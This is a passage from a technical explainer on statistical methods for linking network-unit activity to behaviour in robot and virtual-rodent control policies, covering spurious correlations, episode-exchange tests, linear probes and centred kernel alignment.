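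The investigator first gives each time step a gait phase, for example the time since the left front foot last landed divided by the duration of that stride, and then sorts the time steps by phase into perhaps 24 bins. Within one bin, the investigator can check whether the unit is more active on strides in which the knee bends further. To make the same comparison for all bins together, the investigator removes the cycle average by subtracting each bin's average activation and average knee angle from the values in that bin, and then correlates what remains.

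Suppose the unit and the knee follow the same sine wave with an amplitude of 1, and each also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw correlation is 0.5/0.54, or about 0.93. After subtracting the average cycle from each signal, the correlation is about zero. Neuroscientists have long used a similar correction for neurons that respond to the same stimulus. *Closed Form Jitter Analysis of Neuronal Spike Trains* (2015) traces it to Perkel and colleagues in 1967, who correlated neurons across mismatched trials to estimate the effect of the stimulus, then subtracted that estimate. A walking robot's strides correspond to these trials.

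The cycle average depends on speed and gait, so each condition needs its own average. The residual after subtraction is still autocorrelated, because a long step affects the next one. Subtraction can also remove too much. If a unit only supplies the rhythm, it has no residual activity left to correlate with behaviour, even though silencing it might stop the robot.

Taking the difference between successive values of a sine wave gives another sine wave of the same frequency, so this method, which *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) recommends for drifting series, is no substitute.

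### Four hundred units at once

A correct test at the 5% level still passes about one unrelated unit in 20. In a layer of 400 units, like the first layer of the agents that Meyes and colleagues damaged, about 20 units will seem to correlate with a joint when none of them do. Testing twelve joints gives about 240 false positives, and testing several lags adds more. These numbers are averages. Units in a layer share inputs, so their false positives tend to occur together, and one recording might produce almost none and the next a hundred.

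The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 400 units then has to reach p < 0.000125, which for 51 effective samples requires a correlation of about 0.5. A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported units. An investigator can also build many mismatched data sets, record the largest correlation in the whole layer for each one, and accept only units whose correlations exceed 95% of these maxima. This method accounts for the units' shared inputs. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix p-values that were already wrong.

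### Unrelated data that passed the tests

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, correlated the firing rates of 40,010 neurons, from public recordings of 58 mice, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. By the ordinary test, 70.5% of the neurons were significantly correlated with the price, and 34.7% still were after Bonferroni correction. When he replaced the prices with random numbers, 4.9% were significant by the ordinary test, about what chance should produce at the 5% level. Filtering the slow trends out of the prices greatly reduced the number of correlated neurons, which suggests that slow drift in both series was the main cause of the correlations.

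In the reviews PCI Neuroscience published, one reviewer objected that the point was not new and that neuroscientists almost never average firing over 60 seconds, as Meijer had done. Meijer agreed that the point wasn't new. He repeated the analysis with 500 windows of 300 milliseconds, a common length, and 60.1% of the neurons still passed.

Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode action values, the reward an animal expects from each available action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) challenged this finding on the same grounds. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted as random walks and compared them with action values from an unrelated simulated task. The usual analysis classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when chance should have produced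 just under 10%. It classified the same percentage of simulated neurons that did encode action values, so it couldn't tell the two groups apart.

Real neurons gave similar results. The analysis linked the same unrelated action values to 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then reanalysed an earlier study of rats' basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The usual analysis found action values in 32% of the neurons at a stricter 1% significance level. Only 3.6% remained when they required each neuron's activity to match the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions.

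They also found that neurons can be misidentified for reasons other than chance. In a simulated learner that never computed action values, neurons that tracked the probability of choosing an action were classified as action-value neurons 38% of the time. The two quantities are correlated, and noise often hides the pattern that would distinguish them. Researchers studying control agents face the same difficulty with, for example, a joint's velocity and the torque on it.

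In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied using their earlier recordings from rats and monkeys. They simulated neurons with the same autocorrelation as the real ones, and the ordinary test found action values in a little over 10% of them, rather than the expected 5%. This error is real but much smaller than the one the random walks produced. Under stricter tests, action-value signals in the rats weakened but stayed above chance in several areas, including the striatum.

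Shin and colleagues also argued that comparing a neuron's activity with action values from other sessions can be too strict a test. In their task the better option changed sides after about 40 trials, so the action values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A neuron that truly encoded action values would therefore also correlate with those from other sessions. Their reply is convincing for their own recordings, but it doesn't re-establish the result that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed, which came from another laboratory's data.

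Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared the available remedies. He simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one version the behaviour switched between two values in blocks, and in the other it drifted.

| Method | False positives, switching behaviour | False positives, drifting behaviour |
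|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Prediction of randomly chosen held-out trials | 100% | 100% |
| Prediction of held-out blocks of successive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Prediction of later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Conservative linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

For the three prediction methods, Harris counted a false positive whenever the neurons improved the prediction at all.

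Harris's results for phase randomisation conflict with those of Shin and colleagues. This method splits a series into sine waves, shifts each by a random amount and adds them up again. Harris found many false positives, whereas Shin and colleagues found a rate of about 5%, probably because their test data differed. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain that the method is valid for stationary Gaussian series, meaning bell-curve noise whose statistics stay the same over time. Shin and colleagues' simulated firing rates were close to this, but Harris's were not because they shifted suddenly.

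### Exchanging episodes

Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repetitions of an experiment, not across the moments of a single run. This definition suits control agents well because running another episode takes only computing time.

The investigator records several episodes of equal length under the same conditions, computes r between a unit and an action within each, and averages the results. The investigator then pairs the activations from each episode with the actions from a different one and recomputes the average. The mismatched series are still smooth but have no real connection. After many such pairings, the p-value is the share that correlate at least as strongly as the true pairing. When Meijer did the equivalent, using prices from other dates, 5.6% of his neurons passed. With a more common control, shuffling the individual time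 points of the prices, 41.5% passed, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that causes chance correlations.

Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings of neural activity with behaviour. The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of pairings. Testing 400 units at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction requires p-values below 1/8,000, so it needs at least eight episodes, which allow 40,320 pairings.

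Shin and colleagues' objection applies here if every episode begins from the same pose. The robot may then take its steps at the same moments each time, so mismatched episodes correlate almost as well as matched ones and the test misses real relationships. Starting each episode at a random gait phase prevents this. But any unit that follows the gait will then pass the test, so the investigator should remove the cycle average first. Conditions that vary between episodes can also create a correlation, such as a slippery floor that changes both the activations and the movements.

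Experimenters can run a stronger test when they control one of the series. If a random rule sets the Go1's commanded velocity, they can generate 1,000 more command sequences by the same rule and check whether a unit's activation correlates more strongly with the real sequence than with the ones the robot never received. Harris considers this the most reliable method, and the only one in his comparison that can show causation. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* therefore advises experimenters to randomise everything they can.

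### Shifting one series in time

An investigator who has only one long episode can shift the activations relative to the actions and see whether the correlation drops. In a circular shift, the values pushed off the end return at the beginning. Harris found that circular shifts produce too many false positives, because the join usually creates a sudden jump, which makes the shifted series correlate less well than the original.

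Periodic signals cause two further problems. If the recording contains a whole number of cycles, a shift by a full stride restores the original alignment, and a shift by half a stride gives the same correlation with the opposite sign. For a unit exactly in step with a joint in a 24-step stride, one shift in twelve correlates as strongly as the real data, so the p-value can't fall below 8% and even a perfect relationship fails the test at the 5% level. If the recording instead ends halfway through a cycle, the two parts of the shifted series are out of step and their contributions to the correlation partly cancel. The real correlation then looks unusually strong by comparison, and in a long recording roughly 40% of unrelated pairs of sine waves would pass.

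A linear shift avoids the join by comparing the middle of one series with earlier and later stretches of the other. With shifts of up to 19 steps each way, the unshifted correlation is significant only if it exceeds all 38 shifted ones. Yuan and Shou proved that this keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% if one of the series is stationary. But in a rhythmic recording, the 38 shifts include shifts of half a stride, so the test will rarely detect anything until the investigator removes the cycle average.

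### Held-out episodes, untrained networks and seeds

Fitting a relationship on some of the data and testing it on the rest is a standard safeguard, but it fails if both parts come from the same episode. As Meijer explained to his reviewers, when one trial is left out, its neighbours stay in the training data, and they are nearly copies of it. The investigator should instead hold out whole episodes and predict them with weights fitted on the others. Even this can mislead if all episodes share a time course. When a robot starts each run from a standstill, any unit whose activation settles over the first few seconds will predict anything else that settles over the same period, even in held-out episodes. The investigator can check for this by pairing the activations from one episode with the behaviour from another. If the predictions are just as good for these mismatched pairs, the shared time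 course is enough to explain the correlation.

A correlation can pass all these checks and still have nothing to do with what the agent learned. As with the maps of activity, the investigator can test for this by replaying the recorded observations through networks with random weights. Many units in these networks will follow the gait, since a weighted sum of sine waves at one frequency is another sine wave at that frequency, whatever the weights. If trained units correlate with the knee no better than untrained ones do, training can't explain the correlation.

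For a claim about a kind of agent, each training seed counts as one observation, however long the recording. Since units don't match across seeds, the investigator has to compare networks using a single number for each, such as the share of its units that pass the exchange test. Harris similarly argues that when each session records different neurons, the recordings support conclusions about the population but not about particular cells. If the trained network scores higher than its untrained counterpart in all five of five seeds, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06, and if it does so in all six of six, the test gives p = 0.03.

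## Decoding movement and surroundings from a whole layer

Testing units one at a time can miss a quantity spread across a layer. Even if a weighted sum of 50 units tracks a robot's forward speed, each unit may correlate with speed only weakly. Researchers look for such quantities with a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from all of a layer's activations.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

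Suppose the target is the Go1's forward speed and the layer is its last hidden layer, with 128 units. The investigator records 50 rollouts, sets 15 aside, and uses the other 35 to find the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − b − w·hₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yₜ is the speed at step t and hₜ the 128 activations. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes this ridge regression. If the activations and the target are centred on zero, the solution is

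w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

where H has a row for each time step and a column for each unit, and I is the identity matrix.

The penalty is needed because units carry overlapping information, so many sets of weights fit the training rollouts almost equally well. Some of these sets rely on huge positive and negative weights that stop cancelling on new data. The investigator chooses λ by trying several values on a few of the 35 rollouts. It makes sense to rescale every unit to the same variance first, because the penalty falls hardest on units with small activations, and the size of an activation is arbitrary in a ReLU network.

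The score comes from the 15 rollouts set aside:

R² = 1 − Σₜ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σₜ (yₜ − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average speed in those rollouts. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The investigator repeats the fit for each layer with the same rollouts. A drop from one layer to the next means that a weighted sum recovers the speed less accurately, though a more flexible decoder might still recover it as well.

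Some researchers use flexible decoders. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a neural network that recovered terrain shape and foot contacts from a middle layer of a frozen walking policy that had no terrain sensors. The network also estimated its own uncertainty, which stayed high after the robot had climbed a step. But a flexible decoder may compute a quantity itself from simpler information in the layer, so its success is weaker evidence of what the policy has computed.

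A probe's weights don't reliably show which units affect the action. In the earlier three-unit example, the action was h₁ + h₂, and h₃ matched it perfectly without being connected to the motor. A ridge probe for the action with a very small penalty gives h₁ and h₂ weights of ⅓ each, but gives h₃ a weight of ⅔ even though it has no effect on the action.

### Decoding and encoding

A probe decodes a layer by predicting behaviour or surroundings from its activity, which shows whether those quantities can be recovered from the layer. An encoding model does the reverse, predicting each unit's activation from measured variables such as joint angles, speed and gait phase to find what accounts for the unit's activity.

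Decoding a variable from a layer and predicting single units from that variable can give very different results. Let v be the robot's speed and g an unrelated signal with the same variance. If one unit outputs v + 10g and another outputs 10g, subtracting the second from the first recovers the speed exactly, so decoding scores 1. But speed explains only about 1% of the first unit's variance and none of the second's. Conversely, if a unit outputs the absolute value of a hip angle that swings evenly around zero, the angle predicts the unit perfectly, but a linear probe on that unit can't recover the angle at all.

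Neither regression shows what causes what. Speed may be decodable because the network measures it, because the network produces it, or because both speed and activity depend on the commanded velocity.

### A robot that climbs stairs without seeing them

Pan and colleagues probed the humanoid version of SleepWalking, their policy for crossing stairs without terrain sensors. Its actor has a recurrent layer, a "shared trunk" of 256 units, and two policy-head layers of 256 and 128 units before the action output. They froze the trained actor, fitted separate ridge probes to the trunk and both head layers, and tested the probes in simulated environments that had supplied no training data.

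Training had already pushed this network to represent most of what the probes looked for. During training, a second branch ran from the trunk and predicted the robot's linear velocity at the next time step, its next observation without sensor noise, and a scan of 54 ground heights. The simulator supplied the correct answers, and the branch's error was added to the reinforcement-learning loss:

L = L_RL + λ_rec ‖W(yₜ₊₁ − ŷₜ₊₁)‖²

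where W rescales the different quantities and λ_rec sets how much the predictions count. This error adjusted the trunk and the recurrent layer, so good scores at the trunk are expected, as Pan and colleagues say themselves. They put more weight on the two head layers, which received no direct training signal from the predictions. The scores below come from the last of these, just before the action. One column is for the true quantity and the other for the extra branch's estimate of it.

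| Target | R², true value | R², branch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity of the trunk of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Angular velocity of the trunk of the body | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Whole observation (50 numbers) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Ground heights (54 numbers) | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Only the column of true values measures information about the world. The branch computes its estimates from the trunk's activations, so a probe can recover an estimate well even when the estimate is wrong. The gap is large for ground heights, with 0.54 for the true values and 0.92 for the estimates. The branch tends to smooth stair edges into a ramp, and the last layer matches this ramp better than it matches the stairs.

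The whole observation can also score high when some components are decoded poorly, because Pan and colleagues weight each component by its variance and a few highly variable components can dominate. Joint velocities are part of the observation and score only 0.50. For the total to reach 0.97, they can make up no more than about 7% of its variance.

The network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so a linear probe on that layer can always recover the current action exactly, apart from any random part. In smooth movement the previous action is similar to the current one, which makes the probe's score for the previous action less impressive.

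Terrain information might survive the head layers even without training. A layer of 256 units with random weights would normally preserve all the information in a 256-unit trunk, because SleepWalking's nonlinearity never maps two different sums to the same output. Much of that information might also stay linearly decodable. Replacing the head layers with random ones and refitting the probes would show how much of the result is due to learning.

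The timing of the estimates is better evidence that the network gathers information about the ground through contact. When the humanoid's foot first hit a stair, the estimated slope was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate rose above 0.5 radians 0.42 seconds later, as the other foot struck the stair repeatedly, and moved back towards the true value once the first foot was standing on the step. This sequence would be unlikely if the network only relayed the current posture, but it comes from a single stair climb and may not be typical.

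Pan and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in a Go1. The true direction of gravity was easier to decode than in the humanoid (R² of 0.85 against 0.69), while the estimated ground heights were harder (0.72 against 0.92). They suggest that the Go1 represents terrain more through the tilt of its body. But the comparison only weakly supports this, because the two robots tilt by different amounts on the same stairs and R² depends on how much the target varies.

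### What a score has to beat

The first baseline for a layer is the observation itself. SleepWalking's actor receives the joint velocities directly, so a probe on its input would score close to 1, limited only by sensor noise. The last layer's score of 0.50 therefore means that joint velocity has become harder to read on the way through the network. Linear velocity and ground height are more interesting targets because they are missing from the input. For a feedforward policy, the current observation is a sufficient baseline, since every activation is a function of it. A recurrent policy should also be compared with a stretch of past observations, with λ chosen separately for that probe because the history contains so many numbers.

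In *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026), this comparison changed the meaning of a high score. Leeftink and colleagues trained recurrent policies to steady an oscillating system from noisy observations of only one of its two variables. The probe's target was the co-state, which measures how much the remaining cost would change if the system's state shifted slightly. For a GRU (a type of recurrent network) trained on reward alone, the probe's R² was 0.870. But a linear model given the system's true state also scored 0.870, so the probe got nothing from the GRU's memory that accurate tracking of the state wouldn't provide. Only one of the six network types clearly beat this baseline after training on reward alone. Adding a training term for the co-state raised the GRU's score to 0.950.

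A probe can score above that baseline even if training did not teach the network to represent the target. The GRU's 64 units can contain nonlinear functions of the state, and a weighted sum of these can fit a nonlinear target better than a weighted sum of the state variables can. An untrained network of the same size also provides such functions and, if it is recurrent, carries traces of past observations. Probes therefore need the same comparison with random weights as correlations do.

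The comparison can also use a network that did not need to learn the quantity. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent policies for the two-legged robot Cassie. Some policies trained in a simulator that randomly changed 61 physical parameters, such as joint masses and damping, between episodes, and others trained with fixed physics. They then used a decoder to estimate the parameters from each policy's memory. For most parameters, the decoder was no more accurate with the policies trained on varied physics. The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, where its average error was 1.77 mm for those policies and 2.99 mm for the others.

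Without the second group, every decodable parameter might have looked like something the policies had learned to estimate. Siekmann and colleagues conclude that masses and damping mattered too little to be worth tracking. The difference for the pelvis is harder to interpret because the two groups also moved differently. Under four of ten test settings, policies trained with fixed physics fell within two seconds on average. Feeding both groups the same observations would remove the difference in movement. Decoding physical parameters also requires holding out whole episodes, because each parameter stays constant throughout an episode. A decoder trained on other moments from the same episode can recognise the episode instead of recovering the parameter.

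Training a probe on shuffled targets shows how well it scores when activations are paired with the wrong targets. As with correlations, the investigator should swap whole episodes rather than shuffle single time steps. The probe trained on these mismatched pairs should score around zero or below on new mismatched pairs. If shared stride timing or a shared starting sequence raises that score to 0.4, the investigator must compare the real score with 0.4 rather than zero.

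### When the agent chooses its own test data

An agent's behaviour determines which situations appear in the probe's data, and this alone can change R². Suppose a probe's errors in forward speed have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. If the robot's speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, R² is 0.96. If a steadier policy reduces the standard deviation of the speed to 0.2, the same errors give an R² of 0.75.

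In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) measured the effect of behaviour in agents whose task has a hidden state that the experimenter knows exactly. The task involves no body or physics. A small machine moves between a few internal states as it receives symbols, and the agent sees the symbols but never the state. The agent chooses about half of the symbols and the rest are random. If the machine finishes in an accepted state, the agent earns a reward. One such machine reads binary digits and tracks the remainder when the number they form is divided by five.

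Because the states are categories, the probe is a linear classifier. Allchin scores it by recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If that guess is right 30% of the time and the probe 65% of the time, recovery is 0.5. He split the data by episode and also checked the probes against arbitrary labels.

For the divide-by-five machine, recovery with the same network weights was 0.48 when the agent played and 0.26 when every symbol was random. An agent that steers the machine makes its states more predictable, possibly from cues the agent can see, such as the time remaining. Random play breaks many of the links between such cues and the states. In a larger test with 153 machines, Allchin counted recovery below 0.5 as a failure to learn the state. By this measure, 106 machines failed with the agents'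 own play and 112 with random play, including 102 that failed with both. The change of data therefore mattered a great deal for some networks but had little effect on the total number of failures.

To measure the best the architecture could do, he also trained the same kind of recurrent network directly to identify the state. It was almost perfectly accurate, so a low score from a reward-trained agent reflected a failure of learning rather than a lack of capacity.

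A smaller experiment with a language model shows why the score before training matters. On a divide-by-seven machine, a probe identified the machine's state with 87% accuracy before any reinforcement learning, against 14% by chance. During a later period of high reward, probe accuracy was 100% and 46% on two checkpoints of the same model saved 15 training iterations apart. Someone who tested only the checkpoint with 100% accuracy might have credited reinforcement learning with a representation that was mostly there at the start.

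### Decodable information that the network may not use

The Go1's 12 outputs are weighted sums of 128 activations, so the activations can change in at least 116 independent directions without affecting the action. A probe could recover ground height perfectly from one of these directions, even though changes along it would have no effect on the legs.

To test whether a decoded direction matters, an experimenter can remove it. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, the edited activations are

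h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and the experimenter compares the resulting behaviour with the effect of removing a random direction. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, did this in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. They did not study motor control, and the network learned from correct solutions, not from reward. On Sudoku, probes detected whether a digit broke the row, column or box rule with about 88% accuracy. But removing the probes' directions had only small effects on Sudoku and maze performance, comparable to those of removing random directions. Setting one of the internal states to zero throughout was far more damaging: it cut accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points.

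The accuracy of some of the maze probes may also overstate how much information they recovered. These probes predicted whether the network's answer contained a valid path with 95.7% accuracy from one internal state and 92.1% from the other. But about 93% of the final answers contained a valid path, so always guessing "valid" would be about as accurate. If the probes' test mazes had the same mix of answers, recovery by Allchin's measure would be roughly 0.4 for the first state and slightly below zero for the second.

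If removing a direction doesn't change the behaviour, the network may still use the information, because other directions may carry it too. Rodrigues and Kang found signs of this in the mazes. They repeatedly fitted a probe for "near the goal" to one internal state. The probes reached about 85% accuracy, but their weight vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.06. A stricter experiment would keep fitting probes and removing their directions until no probe could recover the information, then measure the behaviour.

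Allchin's agents show that a decodable state can affect the agent's actions in some networks but not in others trained the same way. In one task, the probes recovered the machine's state well even though the agents played poorly. He edited the activations along the decoded direction to represent a different machine state, then checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. In two of five networks, this happened no more often than with a random edit of the same size. In the other three, it happened more often, in up to 47% of cases, compared with at most 7% for random edits. In seven other networks that he had trained to predict the state, the rates were 32% to 68%, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits.

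## Comparing the structure of activity and behaviour: the virtual rodent

A probe tests for one chosen quantity, so probing for speed reveals nothing about turning. Representational similarity analysis compares the activity of a whole layer with a whole set of behavioural measurements, to test whether similar body movements correspond to similar network activity.

Neuroscientists first used the method with separate stimuli, such as pictures of faces and objects. Movement is continuous, so the investigator first has to divide it into behaviours. An algorithm such as k-means does this by sorting the time steps into a fixed number of clusters according to the body's posture and motion. The investigator then averages each unit's activation within each cluster, which gives a list of average activations for each behaviour. Comparing every pair of lists gives a square matrix with one row and one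 column per behaviour. The behavioural measurements give a second matrix of the same size, even if the layer has 128 units and there are only 30 measurements. Finally, the investigator compares the two matrices.

The averaging loses information. If each cluster covers whole strides, a unit whose activity rises and falls with every step may have the same average in every cluster, and the analysis will miss this variation.

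### Linear centred kernel alignment

A common way to compare the matrices is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The investigator subtracts each unit's mean across behaviours and takes the similarity of two behaviours to be the dot product of their lists. If K is the resulting matrix for activity and L the one for behaviour, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 when the matrices are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

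Suppose a robot has four behaviours: walking straight slowly, walking straight fast, turning slowly and turning fast. Two measurements describe them, speed and turning, each with a value of −1 or 1. The layer has one unit, which follows speed. Each kind of pair in the table fills four of the 16 cells in each matrix.

| Pair of behaviours | Similarity in behaviour | Similarity in activity |
|---|---|---|
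| A behaviour with itself | 2 | 1 |
| Different speed, same turning | 0 | −1 |
| Same speed, different turning | 0 | 1 |
| Different speed, different turning | −2 | −1 |

The products add up to 4 × (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) = 16. The squares add up to 32 for behaviour and 16 for activity. CKA is therefore 16/√512, or about 0.71, which is high for a layer with no information about turning.

Adding a second unit that follows turning raises the score to 1 if both units' activations are the same size. If the speed unit's activations are ten times larger, the score falls back to 0.71, although a linear probe could still recover both quantities perfectly. This happens because CKA weights each principal component (a direction in which the activity varies) by its share of the variance, as *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains. In a ReLU network the size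 of a unit's activations is arbitrary, so two networks with identical behaviour can have different scores.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that rotating the activity or multiplying all of it by the same number doesn't change the CKA score. Renumbering the units doesn't change it either, so researchers can use CKA to compare networks trained from different seeds, which they can't do unit by unit.

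CKA is above zero even for unrelated data. If 128 units and 30 behavioural measurements took independent random values in each of 50 clusters, CKA would be about 0.52. With that many random values, each behaviour resembles itself much more than any other, so both matrices have a strong diagonal, which raises the score. Real units vary together, which usually lowers the chance level. An investigator can estimate the chance level for a particular recording by shuffling the behaviour labels of one matrix and recomputing CKA.

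### A simulated rat with four tasks

Merel and colleagues used this method on their virtual rodent to find out whether a neuroscientist could understand such an agent, a question they adapted from an earlier test on a microprocessor. The rodent's body, based on measurements of laboratory rats, has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, and simulated tendons bend several joints of the spine, neck and tail together. The agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image from a camera on its head, along with joint angles and velocities, touch signals from the paws, and the body's orientation and acceleration.

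One network learned all four tasks. In the first, the rodent runs along a corridor and jumps over gaps. In the second, it collects blue orbs in a maze, and in the third it climbs out of a hilly bowl. The fourth, called two-tap, requires it to touch an orb with a forepaw and again 800 milliseconds later, plus or minus 100 milliseconds. The agent gets no signal identifying the task and has to recognise it from its camera images.

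Sensory input first reaches the core, an LSTM, which is a recurrent layer with gates that control what its memory keeps. The core's output goes to a policy module of one, two or three more LSTM layers, which also receives sensory input directly and produces the action. The critic's errors in predicting reward trained the core, while the actor's errors trained the policy layers. Merel and colleagues blocked the actor's errors from reaching the core, so the core influences movement but was not trained to produce it.

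With this training, a good analysis should find reward-related signals in the core and movement-related signals in the policy layers. A difference between the two parts is therefore partly a result of the design, not a discovery about how agents organise themselves.

They recorded 25 trials of each task for each network architecture. To describe behaviour, they reduced the joint angles and positions to 15 principal components each and separated the movement into frequency bands. The fast band covered 5 to 25 cycles per second and the slow band 0.3 to 5. They prepared eight sets of features in all, including joint angles, joint speeds and actuator forces, and divided each set into 50 clusters. Because every set has its own clusters, the scores for forces and for slow movement come from different divisions of the recording and may have different chance levels. Merel and colleagues describe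 no shuffled baseline, which makes their scores more useful for comparing layers than as absolute measures. (Their appendix also omits the square from the numerator of the CKA formula, presumably by mistake, since a layer would then not score 1 against itself.)

### What the layers' activity resembled

Core units typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, and policy units over less than a second. In the CKA scores, policy layers matched fast movement better than the core did, while the core matched movement moderately and slow features more strongly. In networks with three policy layers, the first matched slow features more strongly and the last matched fast ones. This order would fit a hierarchy in which each layer adds detail to a general plan, though Merel and colleagues call the evidence only "somewhat consistent" with one.

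They also found that activity resembled posture and behaviour more than actuator forces, even in the last policy layer. They suggest that the network produces movement through representations of behaviour. The example with speed and turning shows why this doesn't follow from CKA alone. The network computes its action from the last layer, so the information needed for the action must be there, but it may occupy directions with little variance. The recordings also came from the LSTMs' cell states, their internal memories, which pass through another gate before they affect the output. Merel and colleagues say that the strength of a match directly reflects how well a linear decoder could tell behaviours apart, but in the example the decoder is perfect and the match is 0.71. Fitting a probe for the forces would better test whether the last layer contains them.

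The virtual rodent study compared only behaviours that occurred in both tasks of a pair, to see whether the agent reused activity across tasks. The policy layers had similar activity patterns in the maze and two-tap tasks, and in the maze and corridor tasks, but the core did not. Networks with a single policy layer shared more activity across tasks than deeper ones, possibly because they had less capacity for separate solutions. Some of this similarity probably comes from the inputs. A running rodent produces much the same joint-movement signals in any task, and these go straight to the policy layers, whereas the core also has to identify the task and predict its particular rewards. The comparison with an untrained network would also help show how much of the similarity comes from the inputs.

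During the 800-millisecond interval between the two taps, different units peaked in activity at different moments, and together their peaks covered the whole interval. Sorting any set of units by peak time produces a diagonal, even with random data, so plots of such sequences need careful interpretation. The evidence is stronger for running, where Merel and colleagues sorted the units by their peaks in one task and found largely the same order in the other tasks. In the tapping task, activity also varied less between the two taps than before or after them. The units have no noise of their own, so their variability comes from the random part of the action, which changes what the rodent senses next. Lower variability could therefore mean that the rodent moves more consistently when timing matters.

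Merel and colleagues also looked for rotations, activity that circles in a plane. They found slower rotations in the core than in the policy layers. In the two-tap task, the fastest rotation in the core accompanied the approach to a reward, while the fastest in the policy layers tracked the phase of running. Rhythmic movement can produce rotations by itself, so separate tests are needed to show that they reflect the network's own dynamics.

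### Silencing units and evoking spins

All of this evidence is correlational, so Merel and colleagues also altered activity in two networks trained with different seeds. Each network had its own habitual way of reaching the orb in the two-tap task, such as rearing up or making a spinning jump. The researchers ranked units by how strongly their activity changed during the habitual movement, then held the top-ranked units at their mean values between the first and second taps.

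Silencing 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. In the example trial, the rodent could not perform the jump at all. Silencing core units had a milder effect, and the rodent still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. The appendix plots the success rate at several levels of silencing but doesn't give the rates as numbers. Core silencing did less damage at several of these levels.

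The 64 units were half of the 128-unit layer nearest the output, and silencing that many might disrupt almost any movement. Silencing 64 randomly chosen units would show whether the ranking had found units that mattered especially for the jump. The result for the core is more informative, because it suggests that the policy layers use a signal from the core to aim the jump, even though the core learned only to predict reward. But the evidence comes from two networks and mainly from individual trials.

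To stimulate the network, they recorded the average time course of each unit's cell state during a natural behaviour and imposed it at another time. In the two-tap task, this sometimes made the rodent perform a spin that it normally used when searching the maze. Stimulation worked more reliably in layers closer to the output, and its success depended on the rodent's posture and current behaviour. Stimulating the core rarely produced spins but occasionally produced dashes like those many of the agents made when searching. The appendix again gives the success rates only as a plot.

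### A network that imitates recorded rats

The 2019 virtual rodent learned its own way of moving, so nobody could compare its activity with a real rat's moment by moment. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, solved this by training networks to copy recorded rats. Six cameras filmed rats moving freely in a one-metre-wide arena while electrodes recorded neurons in the dorsolateral striatum of three rats and the motor cortex of three others. The data set covers 607 hours. Software located 23 points on each rat's body in every frame and fitted the simulated skeleton to them.

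The networks learned what control engineers call an inverse-dynamics model. A forward model predicts the next state of the body from its current state and an action. An inverse model does the opposite, computing the action that will take the body from its current state to a desired one:

aₜ = f(sₜ, s*ₜ₊₁, …, s*ₜ₊₅)

Here sₜ is the current state of the simulated body, the s* are the rat's next five recorded poses, which cover 100 milliseconds in most of the networks, and aₜ is a set of torques for 38 actuators. A Harvard article (2024) compares this to reaching for a cup of coffee, where the brain plans a path for the arm and translates it into motor commands.

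Each network has an encoder, which compresses the desired movement and the body's current state into 60 numbers, and a decoder, which combines these numbers with the body's current state to produce the action. Training rewarded the network for matching the rat's position, orientation, joint speeds and paw positions, and penalised large forces. Aldarondo and colleagues trained the networks on 842 five-second clips, about 70 minutes in total, and then had them imitate the whole data set. The simulation reset the body whenever it strayed too far from the rat's movements. Networks with recurrent decoders imitated best.

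### Predicting the activity of real neurons

With the network's random noise switched off, every 20 milliseconds of a rat's neural activity had a matching set of network activations. Aldarondo and colleagues used an encoding model to predict each neuron's number of spikes (electrical pulses) in each 20-millisecond bin:

log λₜ = b + w·xₜ

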